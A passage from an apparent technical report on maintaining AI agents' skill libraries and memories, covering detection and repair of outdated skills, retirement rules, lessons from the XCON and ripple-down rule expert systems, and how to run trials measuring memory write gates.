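SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. If the controls were unrelated, this would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.6%, but they are variations on 49 skills, so the evidence is weaker. The 76% detection rate is less certain because it is based on only 42 changes. With the other four models, SkillGuard found between 24% and 62% of the changes. Trial runs found all of them but need a complete working environment.

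Fan and colleagues also scanned 49 real skills for changes that nobody had listed in advance. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, a precision of 86%. Reviewers later decided the other two were outdated as well. But SkillGuard missed 10 of the 22 skills known to be outdated, so an operator who re-tests only flagged skills will leave many outdated ones in use.

Some of these misses are hard to avoid. In the per-type results, SkillGuard found every changed address and version number but only three of five changes to data formats, which often appear only in prose or sample output. Its live checks use public sources such as package registries, so they are unlikely to detect an upgrade to a company's own servers unless the operator adds a check for it.

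### Turning a warning into a repair

When an assumption fails, SkillGuard gives a model the skill, the failed assumption, the text that contains it and, if known, the old and new values. The model writes up to two repairs, and the system keeps the first that passes an automatic check.

| Information given to the model | Skills repaired | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the skill is outdated | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 |
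| A plain description of the change | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 |
| The failed assumption and its evidence | 25 of 32 (78%) | 1 |
| Repeated self-revision | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from telling the model what changed. The difference between the plain description and SkillGuard's full record could be due to chance (p = 0.21). SkillGuard used about 10,000 tokens per skill, compared with 18,000 for repeated self-revision.

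The 78% also leaves out changes that SkillGuard didn't detect. The per-type results add up to 32 of 42 changes detected and 25 repaired, so it both detected and repaired about 60%. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, it detected eight of 11 outdated skills and repaired only three.

The automatic check accepts a repair if the new value appears in the skill and the old value is gone, but it doesn't run the skill. It could accept a script that has the right address but sends its request in the wrong format. It can also reject a valid repair that expresses the new requirement differently. A repaired skill therefore needs to pass its regression tests before the agent uses it again. None of the three changes to login methods led to a successful repair, probably because such changes often require new steps as well as a new value.

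Updating a skill after a whole release is harder than replacing one value. Duan and colleagues gave six models the official code changes for each release and asked them to update the skills without touching lines that were still valid. They scored the edits with

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the share of outdated lines that the model changed and P is the share of its changes that were to outdated lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.7%, and the worst averaged 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but on average it edited nearly three times as many lines as were outdated. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of them.

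Telling the models which files were affected raised the average score on the 20 hardest releases from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was only part of the problem. Some edits to valid lines may have been harmless, and the researchers didn't test the updated skills on real tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but these results are a reason to test updates before installing them.

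### Choosing between repair, rollback and retirement

Running the tests with the current skill, with its previous version and without any skill usually gives enough information to choose.

| Test result | Action |
|---|---|
| The current version fails and the previous one passes | Roll back |
| Both versions fail, and so does the agent without the skill | Suspend the skill and repair it |
| Both versions fail, but the agent succeeds without the skill | Suspend it and consider retirement |
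| The agent succeeds only with the skill | Keep it |
| The agent succeeds with and without the skill | Consider retirement for this model |

Rollback works when a bad edit caused the failure. If the upload tool has dropped `--legacy`, an older script with the same flag will fail too, unless the operator can also restore the older tool. Rolling back may also remove a security fix. Fixes need testing too, because Huang and colleagues found that only a small fraction of security-related edits reduced the risks reported by a scanner.

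One bad month shouldn't be enough to remove a skill with a long record of success. *SkillForge* (2026) first demotes such a skill from "stable" to "active", and only active skills can be retired. This offers limited protection, because the system can demote and retire a skill in the same maintenance cycle. Requiring failures in two separate cycles would be safer, as long as the agent can't use the skill in the meantime.

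### Maintaining the library as a whole

A library can also deteriorate through duplicates, missing checks and skills that no longer work together. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes each skill with a five-part contract. For the upload skill, the precondition is a finished program and a server login, the operation is the script, and the product is the file on the server. The validator compares that file with the original, and the known failures include a lost connection.

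SkillOps uses these contracts and the agent's logs to calculate five health measures, most of which have a corresponding repair.

| Measure | What it measures | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Share of recent calls in which the skill succeeded | Retire if low and a duplicate exists |
| Redundancy | Size of the largest group of equivalent skills it belongs to | Merge duplicates |
| Compatibility | Share of connected skills whose inputs and outputs match | Add a converter |
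| Failure risk | Share of runs that fail | Repair |
| Validation gap | Whether the skill lacks a check of its result | Add a check |

Retiring a skill only when it has a duplicate protects rare but necessary skills. Fixed rules handle most of the maintenance, so the model calls for maintaining 2,000 skills cost less than a cent. However, the released version repairs a skill by copying missing files from a matching skill, so it can't adapt the upload script to a new tool.

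The paper's summary reports gains of 0.68 to 2.90 percentage points when retrieval-based agents used the maintained library, but the smallest such gain in its table is 1.00. Each agent made 555 attempts with each library, so one point is about six attempts. Gains this small could easily be due to chance.

The test was also far from normal use. The skills came from SkillsBench's professional tasks, but the agents planned household chores in ALFWorld. A plan counted as successful only if it exactly matched a stored sequence of actions, and the agents never carried out their plans. Song and colleagues enlarged their libraries with deliberately damaged copies of skills, such as ones with missing checks or mismatched outputs, faults that SkillOps looks for. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 200-skill library behind these gains contained any damaged copies. SkillOps is therefore more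 useful as a maintenance checklist than as evidence of how much maintenance helps.

### Retiring skills that keep failing

SELM, the system that tests a whole library before accepting changes, also retires individual skills. Hu and colleagues gave each skill a utility score between 0 and 1, which the system updates after each batch of tasks:

new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average score on tasks that used the skill.

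A separate confidence count rises or falls by one when a model reviewing the runs votes for or against the skill. SELM retires a skill if its utility drops below 0.05 or its confidence drops below zero. The published algorithm, unlike the paper's text, also retires skills whose confidence is exactly zero.

If every task that uses a skill fails, a utility of 0.5 falls below the limit after five updates. But a useless skill can stay above the limit if the agent often succeeds anyway. If the agent solves 40% of the tasks where it loads the skill, the utility will settle near 0.4, whether or not the skill helped.

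SELM moves retired skills to a "graveyard" and rejects any new skill with the same name. On SpreadsheetBench, removing this rule lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 50.4%. The rule matches only exact names, so a retired `legacy_upload` could return unchanged as `upload_with_legacy`. It would also block a corrected skill that kept the old name. An operator could instead save the tests that a retired skill failed and require any similar skill to pass them.

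The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) instead deletes a skill after five rounds in which the agent doesn't select it. This suits a short research project, but not a company that needs some skills only rarely.

### Why equal scores can mislead

Several published methods retire a skill when the agent's scores with and without it are nearly the same. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, argue that this confuses two opposite situations. If the agent scores 100% both ways, the model no longer needs the skill, but if it scores 0% both ways, the model can't do the task with or without the skill. The difference is zero in both cases, so repeating the test can't tell them apart.

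In one evaluation of 49 public software skills, 39 made no difference to the pass rate. The agent passed every task with and without 24 of those skills, and failed some tasks with and without the other 15. An operator might retire the 24, but the other 15 may need repair.

Wang and colleagues propose retiring a skill for a given model when the model scores at least 80% without it. A high score could also mean that the test was too easy, so they also require that the skill improve another model's score on the same task by more than 10 points. Nearly half of the tasks with high scores failed this requirement.

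They compared their rule with an older one that retires a skill when the skill changes the score by less than 10 points. On 844 skills, the older rule retired 57.5% of those where the model did badly both with and without the skill. Their rule retired none of these, because by definition it never retires a skill when the unaided score is low. In a fairer test, they used one task to make the decision and another to judge it. The older rule wrongly retired such skills in 45% of 29 decisions, and their rule did so in 14%.

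The new rule's practical benefit is less clear. On SkillsBench, it removed 18 skills and the older rule removed 31. Neither set of removals detectably lowered the score, although removing every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. In the larger test, 39 of the 223 skills the new rule retired were still raising the score by at least 10 points. Other skills may be worth keeping because they save time, as in the MUSE-Autoskill tests.

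A retired skill should stay available to other models, because decisions differed between pairs of models for 14–23% of skills. For the same reason, an operator should repeat the unaided tests after changing models. Reusing the existing tasks makes this 61% cheaper than starting again. Testing on several different tasks is more reliable than repeating one. Running three tasks once each led to an estimated 11.4% of wrong decisions, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times.

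### A monthly schedule for 200 skills

Suppose 20 of a company's 200 skills can delete data, change permissions or spend money. The operator tests these every month and a third of the other 180 each month, so that every skill gets at least one test a quarter. SkillGuard checks all 200 monthly, and the operator also tests any skill it flags. The example uses these invented figures:

- One skill in ten goes stale each month.
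- Each test uses six different tasks, run once each at $0.50 per run, and identifies every stale skill.
- Checking a skill's assumptions costs $0.05.
- Half of the automatic repairs work. A person fixes the others in 30 minutes each, at $60 an hour.

SkillGuard's detection rates come from its scan of real skills, in which it flagged 55% of outdated skills and 7% of sound ones.

| Monthly work | Skills | Test runs | Cost |
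|---|---|---|---|
| Check assumptions | 200 | 0 | $10 |
| Test high-stakes skills | 20 | 120 | $60 |
| Test a third of the others | 60 | 360 | $180 |
| Test flagged skills that aren't due | 14 | 84 | $42 |
| Test 20 automatic and 10 manual repairs | 20 | 180 | $90 |
| Repair by hand | 10 | 0 | $300 |
| Total | | 744 | $682 |

The total excludes repeat tests after chance failures and the model's work in writing repairs, which takes only about 10,000 tokens per repair. Human repair is the largest cost, so better automatic repairs would save more than cheaper tests.

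Only about half of the 14 flagged skills would really be stale, well below SkillGuard's 86% precision, because only one skill in ten is stale here, compared with 22 of 49 in SkillGuard's scan. SkillGuard would also miss about five stale skills that aren't due for testing, and these would stay in use for one or two more months.

Testing all 200 skills every month would catch those five but would cost $600, compared with $292 for assumption checks and scheduled tests. The extra $308 is worth spending if a stale skill does more than about $38 of damage a month. The re-check formula used for expiry dates can also set each skill's test interval, with more frequent tests for heavily used skills.

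When the company changes models, the operator should run all six tasks for every skill, with and without the skill. That takes 2,400 runs and costs $1,200. The operator can use the same results to find broken skills and choose candidates for retirement, so it makes sense to finish both steps before the new model goes into use.

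## The upkeep of rule-based expert systems as a guide to cost

The prices in that monthly schedule are invented because stored skills are too new to have a long maintenance record. Expert systems, which companies began to rely on around 1980, do have one. These programs apply if-then rules that people wrote by hand after interviewing specialists. Their owners had to keep correcting thousands of small rules as products and practices changed, and someone running a large skill library is in roughly the same position.

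### Seven years of R1

R1 configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers could choose from hundreds of components. The program added any parts missing from an order and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University led its development. Digital called it XCON and used it regularly from January 1980.

McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the first prototype took three person-months and could already configure simple orders. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, so handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. The later figures in the table come from Polit's *R1 And Beyond* and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

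| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

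Most of the growth in late 1980 came from new demands rather than from fixing mistakes. Of the about 350 rules added, only about 100 filled gaps that problem reports had revealed. The rest gave R1 new abilities, such as planning the layout of a computer room. One was needed because a feature that Digital had requested turned out to be a nuisance. R1 completed every incomplete order, but the factories preferred to assemble what they could while they asked the customer about the rest, so R1 had to configure these orders a second time without the components that lacked a required part.

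Testing before release revealed little of the work R1 would later need. Six specialists checked its output for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. But from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes split fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. So wrong or missing rules affected roughly 16% of orders, and about a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings that someone still had to investigate.

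Digital set up a group of 12 to do this work. Five people maintained the rules, three collected component data, three organised how the rest of the company used the program, and one managed the group. The rule maintainers took about three months to become proficient in the language. Polit, who worked at Digital, writes that the group took about a year to take over maintenance, with much help from Carnegie Mellon. Polit also writes that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. The maintainers had no time for a second system, XSEL, so Digital had to train more people. Its later training programme consisted of a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

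If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, maintainers revise about 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987 but was becoming harder to change. University lecture notes titled *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* put its savings at $25 million a year by 1986, when it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Those savings probably justified the upkeep, but few skill libraries save enough to pay for a staff of 12.

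### Why the rules interfered with one another

R1's rules shared a record of the order and the configuration so far. On every cycle, the software compared all the rules with this record and applied one that matched. This changed the record, which changed which rules matched next. If one matching rule required all the facts that another did and more, the software applied the more specific rule first.

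Suppose the deployment agent's knowledge took this form. Rule 1 uses the plain upload command. Rule 2 adds `--legacy` for server 3, which overrides rule 1 there. Someone then writes rule 3, which compresses very large files when uploading them to server 3. Rule 3 is more specific than rule 2, so it runs first and completes the upload without the flag. Rule 2 has stopped working for very large files, even though nobody edited it.

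At first this caused little trouble. McDermott found that adding new abilities in 1980 required almost no changes to existing rules, although piecemeal additions had made the rule base convoluted. Rewriting it took four person-months and cut it from 750 rules to 500. About 150 rules disappeared because the developers removed duplicates, found more general rules and simplified the program's strategies. McDermott expected that R1 would need more than one such rewrite.

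Digital responded to the later difficulties with RIME, a new rule language that came with a way of dividing the rules into modules. Each maintainer could then specialise in part of a product range that had become too complex for one person. Soloway and colleagues assessed whether this would make maintenance easier, but Digital was still writing XCON's successor in RIME, so it was too early to measure any long-term saving.

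An operator with 50 stored skills is in a similar position to McDermott in 1981, when adding rules was easy. That experience was a poor guide to maintaining 6,200 rules.

### Attaching each correction to the rule that failed

Around 1990, after years of work on Garvan ES-1, a system that interpreted thyroid tests, Paul Compton and Bob Jansen proposed a different way of organising rules. In their method, called ripple-down rules, an expert corrects a wrong answer by attaching an exception to the rule that gave it, and nobody edits or removes the rule itself. The system stores the exception with the case that prompted it, known as the cornerstone case.

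Gaines and Compton work through an example from the thyroid system in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*. The system identifies diagnoses by number. TSH is a hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

| Rule | Condition | Diagnosis | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Two measures of thyroid hormone are low | 32 | Patient 2 |
| Exception to it | TSH is high | 11 | Patient 25 |
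| Exception to the exception | The patient is recorded as sick | 15 | Patient 41 |

Before the last rule was added, patient 41 matched the first two rules and received diagnosis 11, which was wrong. The expert compared patient 41 with patient 25, the stored case for the rule that had failed. Among the differences, only patient 41 was recorded as sick. The expert made that the condition of the new exception, so patient 25 keeps diagnosis 11.

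The software tests the new exception only after the two rules above it have matched, so the exception can't affect a sick patient with normal TSH, and the expert can ignore such patients. This is the main difference from R1, where a new rule competed with all the others. But the stored cases don't guarantee that the exception is right. Another sick patient with high TSH may have correctly received diagnosis 11 in the past, and if nobody stored that case, the check won't reveal that the diagnosis has changed.

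### What the method cost in pathology

Garvan ES-1 had about 650 rules and had become difficult to maintain. Rebuilding it with ripple-down rules reduced it to about 550 simpler ones, and experts could add ten rules an hour instead of about two a day. The work may have been faster partly because the system's answers were already known.

PEIRS, a later system for interpreting pathology results, is better evidence because its expert developed it largely while it was in use. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, by Compton, Ramadan and colleagues, reports that the expert added about 2,400 rules at around three minutes each, without a programmer's help after the initial setup. That comes to about 120 hours. The system was in routine use for four years and covered about a quarter of chemical pathology.

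Its commercial successor, Labwizard, needed about one minute of expert time per rule, even in rule bases with thousands of rules, according to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009). By then, 14 laboratories had built about 100 rule bases with it and processed some 30 million patient reports. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) examined the vendor's logs and found that experts kept adding rules for years and could add them very quickly, whatever the size or age of the rule base. These figures come mostly from the method's developers and the company that sells it, but they cover years of real work.

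XCON's 3,100 yearly changes would have taken one person about a month at PEIRS's pace, or about seven people a full year at the old Garvan pace. XCON probably couldn't have come close to PEIRS's pace, because configuring a computer takes about a thousand linked steps, whereas a thyroid diagnosis is a single decision. Still, the gap between the two paces suggests that how a store is organised can affect its upkeep more than its size does.

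With this method, an exception works only in its own branch, so an expert may have to make the same correction in several places. Richards reports that this usually means two or three corrections, and that commercial versions can copy them automatically. Nested ripple-down rules, a variant in which one set of rules supplies conditions for another, had a more serious problem. Changing one concept could alter others, which made it difficult again to keep the whole rule base consistent. Skills that call other skills could have the same problem.

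### How skill libraries differ

Writing and repairing an entry takes an agent far less work than it took Digital. OPENSKILL created the skills for a task in 39 minutes, and SkillGuard's repairs took about 10,000 tokens each, while a new XCON maintainer needed three months just to learn the language. XCON's record is still useful because someone still has to test the results and fix what the agent can't. In the monthly schedule, repairs by hand accounted for 44% of the total.

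When entries take little effort to write, there are also more of them to maintain. XCON gained about 17 rules a week on average, or about 6,200 in seven years. The agent in Tang and colleagues' experiments could propose up to three lessons after each task, so at 100 tasks a day it could propose that many in three weeks. Even if a gate stored only about a quarter of them, as theirs did in one run, the memory could reach 6,200 entries in under three months. Many would be duplicates, but finding them would add to the maintenance work.

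Unlike R1, a model can ignore a bad instruction, but this helps only some of the time. A few models never acted on the misleading lessons in Nakayashiki's experiment with unreliable tools, but the models that Chen and colleagues tested usually followed wrong advice. A model can also ignore a correction, which makes repairs less dependable. An expert who added an exception to PEIRS knew that it would apply to the next matching patient, whereas an agent may never open the corrected skill.

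Entries written in ordinary language are also harder to correct locally. The ripple-down method depends on finding the one rule that produced the wrong answer. But an agent may have read several memories and a skill before it acted, and may also have relied on its training. Finding the cause can require many repeated runs, and there may be no single cause. A model may even have to judge whether a lesson applies, unless the entry has an explicit precondition like those in SkillOps.

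Agents have an advantage here because they usually read only a few entries at a time. SELM gives its agent three skills per task, so fewer instructions can conflict than in R1, where all the rules competed on every cycle. But a new skill can displace an old one from those three without contradicting it, much as rule 3 kept rule 2 from adding the flag.

### What carries over to agents

The clearest lesson from XCON is that skills will need continuing maintenance. They depend on software that changes, just as XCON's rules depended on Digital's products, and Fan and colleagues found that 22 of the 49 real skills they scanned were outdated. It is much less certain that skills will change at the same rate as XCON's rules. If half of a 200-skill library changed each year, as XCON's rules did, the operator would revise about eight skills a month, fewer than the 20 in the monthly schedule. A skill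 that uses a fast-changing web service may need far more frequent revision, while one that formats reports may need hardly any.

Some evidence also supports narrow corrections, since Tang and colleagues' agent solved fewer tasks when their gate couldn't narrow a lesson's precondition. Storing corrections as exceptions might keep an agent's maintenance work as constant as Labwizard's, but that is conjecture.

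Using this method with agents would require changing two parts of it. The first is the rule that stored cases keep their old answers. Blood results usually mean the same thing from one year to the next, but an upload that needed `--legacy` in February may not need it after the March upgrade. Checking new lessons against that upload would protect the stale rule, so each stored case needs a software version and a way to retire it. The second is the practice of keeping every superseded rule in the chain. A ripple-down system overrides an old rule but leaves it in place, whereas a truth maintenance system withdraws a conclusion when its reason fails. Keeping old rules is harmless when software follows the exceptions, but a model that reads the whole chain may follow the outdated part, as Qwen did in Murshed's test when old and new facts appeared together without dates. Software should therefore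 work out which exception applies and show the agent only the resulting instruction.

McDermott's rewrite and Zhang and Lin's experiment both favour occasional revisions of the whole store over constant small ones, though the first concerns human programmers and the second only 19 puzzles. Zhang and Lin found that models damaged their lessons by rewriting them after every puzzle, while a single update covering all the puzzles did no harm. McDermott's team did its rewrite after most of the rules had accumulated, when it had a fuller picture of the task.

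No one knows whether a library of several thousand skills would become as hard to change as XCON did. A capable model might reorganise the whole library in a day, which Digital's engineers could not do with XCON. But new skills also arrive faster than XCON's rules did, which might make the library hard to change sooner. An operator can watch for this by recording how much work each accepted correction takes, including repairing anything it breaks. If the work per correction rises as the library grows, the library needs reorganising before more skills are added.

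## Measuring whether the safeguards work and what they cost

The work per correction shows how much effort a library takes to maintain, but not whether the safeguards prevent any entrenched errors. To find that out, an operator has to run the same agent with and without a safeguard and compare the results on later tasks. This takes more work than scoring a gate on a list of good and bad entries, and some researchers have done only the scoring.

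### A trial for the deployment agent

Suppose the operator wants to know whether a write gate keeps false lessons like "uploads need the `--legacy` flag" from becoming entrenched. The operator sets up copies of the company's servers and a sequence of 200 jobs, with short network faults at random points in the first 100. Some of these faults will lead the agent to propose false lessons. After job 100, a new release makes the flag skip a check for damaged files. Uploads that use the flag still finish, so the agent doesn't notice the harm that the false lesson now does.

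Four versions of the agent work through the jobs, with the same faults at the same points:

- without memory
- with memory but no safeguards
- with memory and the gate
- with memory and a full check of every entry each time the agent wants to use it.

An error could count as entrenched if the agent still acts on it 50 jobs after storing it. The operator should choose that number, and the rest of the analysis, before the first run. Nakayashiki did this in the experiment on chance failures, and also tested the analysis on simulated data in which lessons had no effect. The analysis found a false effect in at most 0.6% of the simulations. The real experiment took about 124,000 model calls and cost only $543 because each test was a single decision. Trials with complete agent runs need far more computation. Tang and colleagues used about 555,000 model calls and 841,000 verifier calls for the experiments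 they reported.

### Three comparisons

The version without memory shows whether memory is worth having at all. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, define the value of a memory M as the loss it avoids:

V(M) = R(no memory) − R(M),

where R is the agent's expected loss, such as its error rate. The value can be negative, because an agent may use a memory badly. On PersonaMem, a test about users' changing preferences, one model answered 58.1% of the questions correctly with a saved summary of the user's history. It answered 45.7% correctly with no history, so the summary was worth 12.4 points.

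Comparing gated memory with memory that has no safeguards isolates the effect of the gate. A gate also makes the store smaller, which can help by itself, so Zhang and Li also tested a gate that admits entries at random, which is an easy control to add.

Comparing a safeguard with exhaustive verification shows how much more harm it could prevent and what resources that would take. In Tang and colleagues' tests, checking everything led to slightly less harm than their gate in a few settings, but it used far more resources and improved the agent's results little or no further. A very cautious gate also led to little harm, but it rejected so much that the agent learned little.

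### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False acceptance | Bad proposals stored, as a share of all bad proposals |
| False rejection | Good proposals refused, as a share of all good proposals |
| Harm to later tasks | Extra failures or losses in later tasks, compared with the same tasks without the entry |
| Time until removal | Jobs or days from storing a bad entry until the agent stops relying on it |
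| Checks per decision | Test runs, database lookups and other verifier calls for each proposal |
| Model calls | Calls and tokens that the safeguard adds, for each proposal and each later task |
| Delay | Time from proposal to decision, plus any time added to later tasks |
| Review burden | Share of proposals sent to a person, with the minutes each one takes |

Many papers instead report bad entries as a share of everything stored, but that share depends on how many of the proposed entries were bad. In long conversations, Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate let through 30% of the wrong facts and 58% of the correct ones. Half of the test facts were wrong, so wrong facts made up 34% of those stored. If one in ten had been wrong, wrong facts would have made up about 5% of those stored with the same gate.

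A system's false rejection rate depends on what happens to the entries it sends for review. GovMem, the sorting system by Qi and colleagues, rejected none of the 67 safe proposals outright. It stored 30 and sent the other 37 for review. Its false rejection rate is zero if reviewers approve all 37, and 55% if nobody reviews them.

To measure later harm, the operator has to separate mistakes that a memory caused from other mistakes. For PACMI, Wang and colleagues had a judge record whether an answer was correct and, separately, whether it relied on an outdated memory as if it were current. The judge didn't count answers that mentioned the old fact as a contrast or used it to answer a question about the past. The result also depends on how large a drop in performance counts as harm. Tang and colleagues counted a lesson as harmful if performance on held-out tasks dropped at all with it, so bad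 luck in a few runs can make a harmless lesson look harmful.

Some errors will still be in use when the trial ends. Recording them as removed on the last day would make removal look faster than it is, so the operator should report the share still in use after, say, 10, 50 and 100 jobs. Monitoring lessons after they are stored can shorten the time that errors stay in use. Tang and colleagues' system stops retrieving a lesson once its record of violations passes a limit. Without this monitoring, harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 6.5% of those stored, and the share of uses in which a lesson didn't have its expected effect rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

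Overhead depends on how often the agent reuses what it stores. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a DeepSeek model wrote a short summary of each conversation history and later answered questions from that summary and a few retrieved passages. On LoCoMo, the model used ten summaries to answer 1,986 questions, and writing and reading them took 7.3% of the input tokens needed to read the full history every time. On LongMemEval-S, where each history had only one question, the summaries took slightly more tokens than the full histories. The work of checking an item before storage is likewise spread over its later uses, so a trial that is too short makes the overhead look too high.

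### Errors that are too easy to catch

Researchers often plant errors so that they know which entries are bad, but planted errors can be far easier to catch than real ones. ConsistencyGate stored far fewer wrong facts on synthetic texts than on long conversations. On invented cases, GovMem cut the unsafe share from 59.7% to 4.0% and needed much less human review than on real logs.

The agent's own history is a better source of errors. The operator can collect lessons that later proved wrong, including ones that looked well supported, and plant a few errors of known types. The random network faults in the deployment trial are a compromise between collected and planted errors, because the operator knows when each fault occurred but the agent writes the false lesson itself.

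### Scoring the gate and not the later tasks

Counting bad entries doesn't measure how much harm they do, because an entry the agent never retrieves is harmless and a single bad entry about permissions can do a great deal of harm.

Zhang and Li asked questions after their gate had run, but in the conversation tests they had already put the correct facts into memory. They acknowledge that the agent could therefore find the right answer whatever the gate did. On one set of conversations, the answers scored 0.356 with their gate and 0.357 with the random gate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the synthetic test could show a benefit to later answers, and there the score rose from 0.474 to 0.840.

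Qi and colleagues prepared 35 tasks to test for later harm. The agent would receive a false memory in 12 tasks, the review gate would hold back the false memory in another 12, and the agent would receive a safe memory in the remaining 11. They had not run the test when they published, so GovMem's effect on later work is unknown.

### One model behind the benchmark, the gate and the judge

If one model writes the test cases, checks them as the gate and grades the results, the same mistake can pass at every stage. Qwen2.5-32B generated ConsistencyGate's synthetic texts, the facts and the errors, and also served as the gate in the main results. Zhang and Li therefore treat the result on these texts as an upper bound on performance.

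Executable tests avoid most of this problem. If the operator needs a model as judge, a person should grade a sample of its verdicts.

The grading rules also need checking. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, an agent had to keep a finished audit off its list of work. The strict rule accepted the word "reuse" but not "hold", although both kept the audit off the list. Accepting either word raised the number of passes from 17 to 22 out of 28. This increase of 17.9 points, with no change in the agent or its memory, is larger than the effect of many safeguards.

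### Different runs and different orders

The trial also has to separate a safeguard's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Ye and colleagues ran web-browsing agents three times each, without memory and with two published memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The largest gap was 10.4 points, but that was a difference of five tasks in a group of only 48.

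Memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of those. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and both memory systems were compared with the same runs without memory, so the overall increase is more believable than any single figure. An increase is also plausible because early luck changes what an agent stores, which changes how it handles later tasks.

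The order of tasks mattered more than the choice of memory system. In the benchmark's usual order, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks and under 40% of those after roughly the 150th, so agents with memory could collect lessons from easy tasks first. A company's jobs don't arrive sorted by difficulty, and in one shuffled order the success rate was 54.8% without memory, 49.8% with ReasoningBank and 49.1% with Agent Workflow Memory.

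Comparing a memory system with an old baseline can also overstate its benefit. ReasoningBank reported 53.9% with memory on a set of web tasks. Ye and colleagues' agent, which used a newer model, reached 55.3% without memory on the same number of tasks.

If the success rates of two memory agents each vary by 3.3 points between runs, as ReasoningBank's did on the GitLab tasks, a trial needs about 20 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference (80% power). Giving every version the same shuffled orders removes some of the variation and should reduce that number. The operator should look at the worst run as well as the average, because the company will deploy one agent whose memory develops only once.

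### What a rise from 13.3% to 100% shows

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, report a large gain from a write gate in a very small test. They filled a memory with ten true facts and 40 false or outdated ones written to resemble the questions. With all 50 in memory, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13.3% of the questions correctly. The gate then scored each entry by its source's reputation and reliability and by how new its content was. It kept all ten true facts and two to four false ones, and accuracy rose to 100% in each of three runs.

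The test does show how the gate can help. False entries can crowd the true one out of the search results so that the model never sees it, and keeping them out of the store prevents this. The gate doesn't have to be perfect, since a few false entries got through without lowering accuracy. With the gate, answering a question takes only one model call, compared with nine for a method that has a model check each of eight retrieved passages first.

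This gain is a poor guide to how much the gate would help with other memories. With two false entries per true one instead of four, the model scored 100% without the gate, so the benefit depended on the ratio of false entries to true ones. On facts from Wikipedia, with four false entries per true one, the gate raised accuracy from 85.2% to 98.1%. Many of the false statements concerned well-known people and places, and the model could recognise them from its training. The gain was larger on invented drug data that the model couldn't have known. With eight false entries per true one, the gate raised accuracy from 32.0% to 96.6%.

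In the small test, true facts came from reputable sources and false ones from disreputable sources, so the gate could sort them without examining the claims. Zahn and Chana removed one of the source signals in the Wikipedia test and still reached 96.4%, but the gate kept using reputation. The same model also answered the questions and judged the answers. None of the tests included a plausible mistake from a trusted source, such as the upload lesson. The deployment agent wrote that lesson from its own log, and a gate that treats the agent as a trusted source would store it.

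### How many stored entries a trial needs

Tang and colleagues found that 3.6% of stored lessons were harmful with their complete gate, compared with 10.6% when they removed the look-alike tests. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of stored entries needed in each arm (each version under comparison) is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.106 and p₂ = 0.036, this gives 7.84 × 0.1295 / 0.0049, or about 207 stored entries per arm.

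In one run, the complete gate stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. At that rate, storing 207 would take about 760 proposals. Each proposal takes 20 to 40 verifier calls, so the total would be about 15,000 to 30,000 calls. With only 104 stored lessons per arm, the trial would miss a difference of this size about half the time.

The formula assumes independent entries, but lessons from the same run share a memory and a task order. The required number therefore grows by the same factor used to discount correlated reviewers, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is here the number of lessons per run and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 lessons per run and a correlation of only 0.05, each arm needs about 400 stored entries. Detecting a drop in a rarer harm, from 2% to 1%, takes about 2,300 independent entries per arm, so an operator worried about rare disasters will learn more from tests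 aimed at those cases.

### When a gate is worth its cost

A gate can prevent errors and still cost more than it saves. Compared with storing everything, its net value per proposal is

b × d × H − (1 − b) × f × V − c,

where b is the share of proposals that are bad, d the share of those that the gate catches, and H the harm it avoids each time. On the cost side, f is the share of good proposals that it refuses, V is the value of a good entry and c is the cost of checking a proposal.

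Suppose 10% of proposed entries are bad, and each bad entry would do $20 of harm if stored. The gate catches 70% of the bad entries but also refuses 30% of the good ones, which are worth $3 each, and each check costs $0.50. Per proposed entry, the gate avoids $1.40 of harm, loses $0.81 in good entries and costs $0.50, for a net gain of $0.09.

| Change to the example | Net value per proposal |
|---|---|
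| None | $0.09 |
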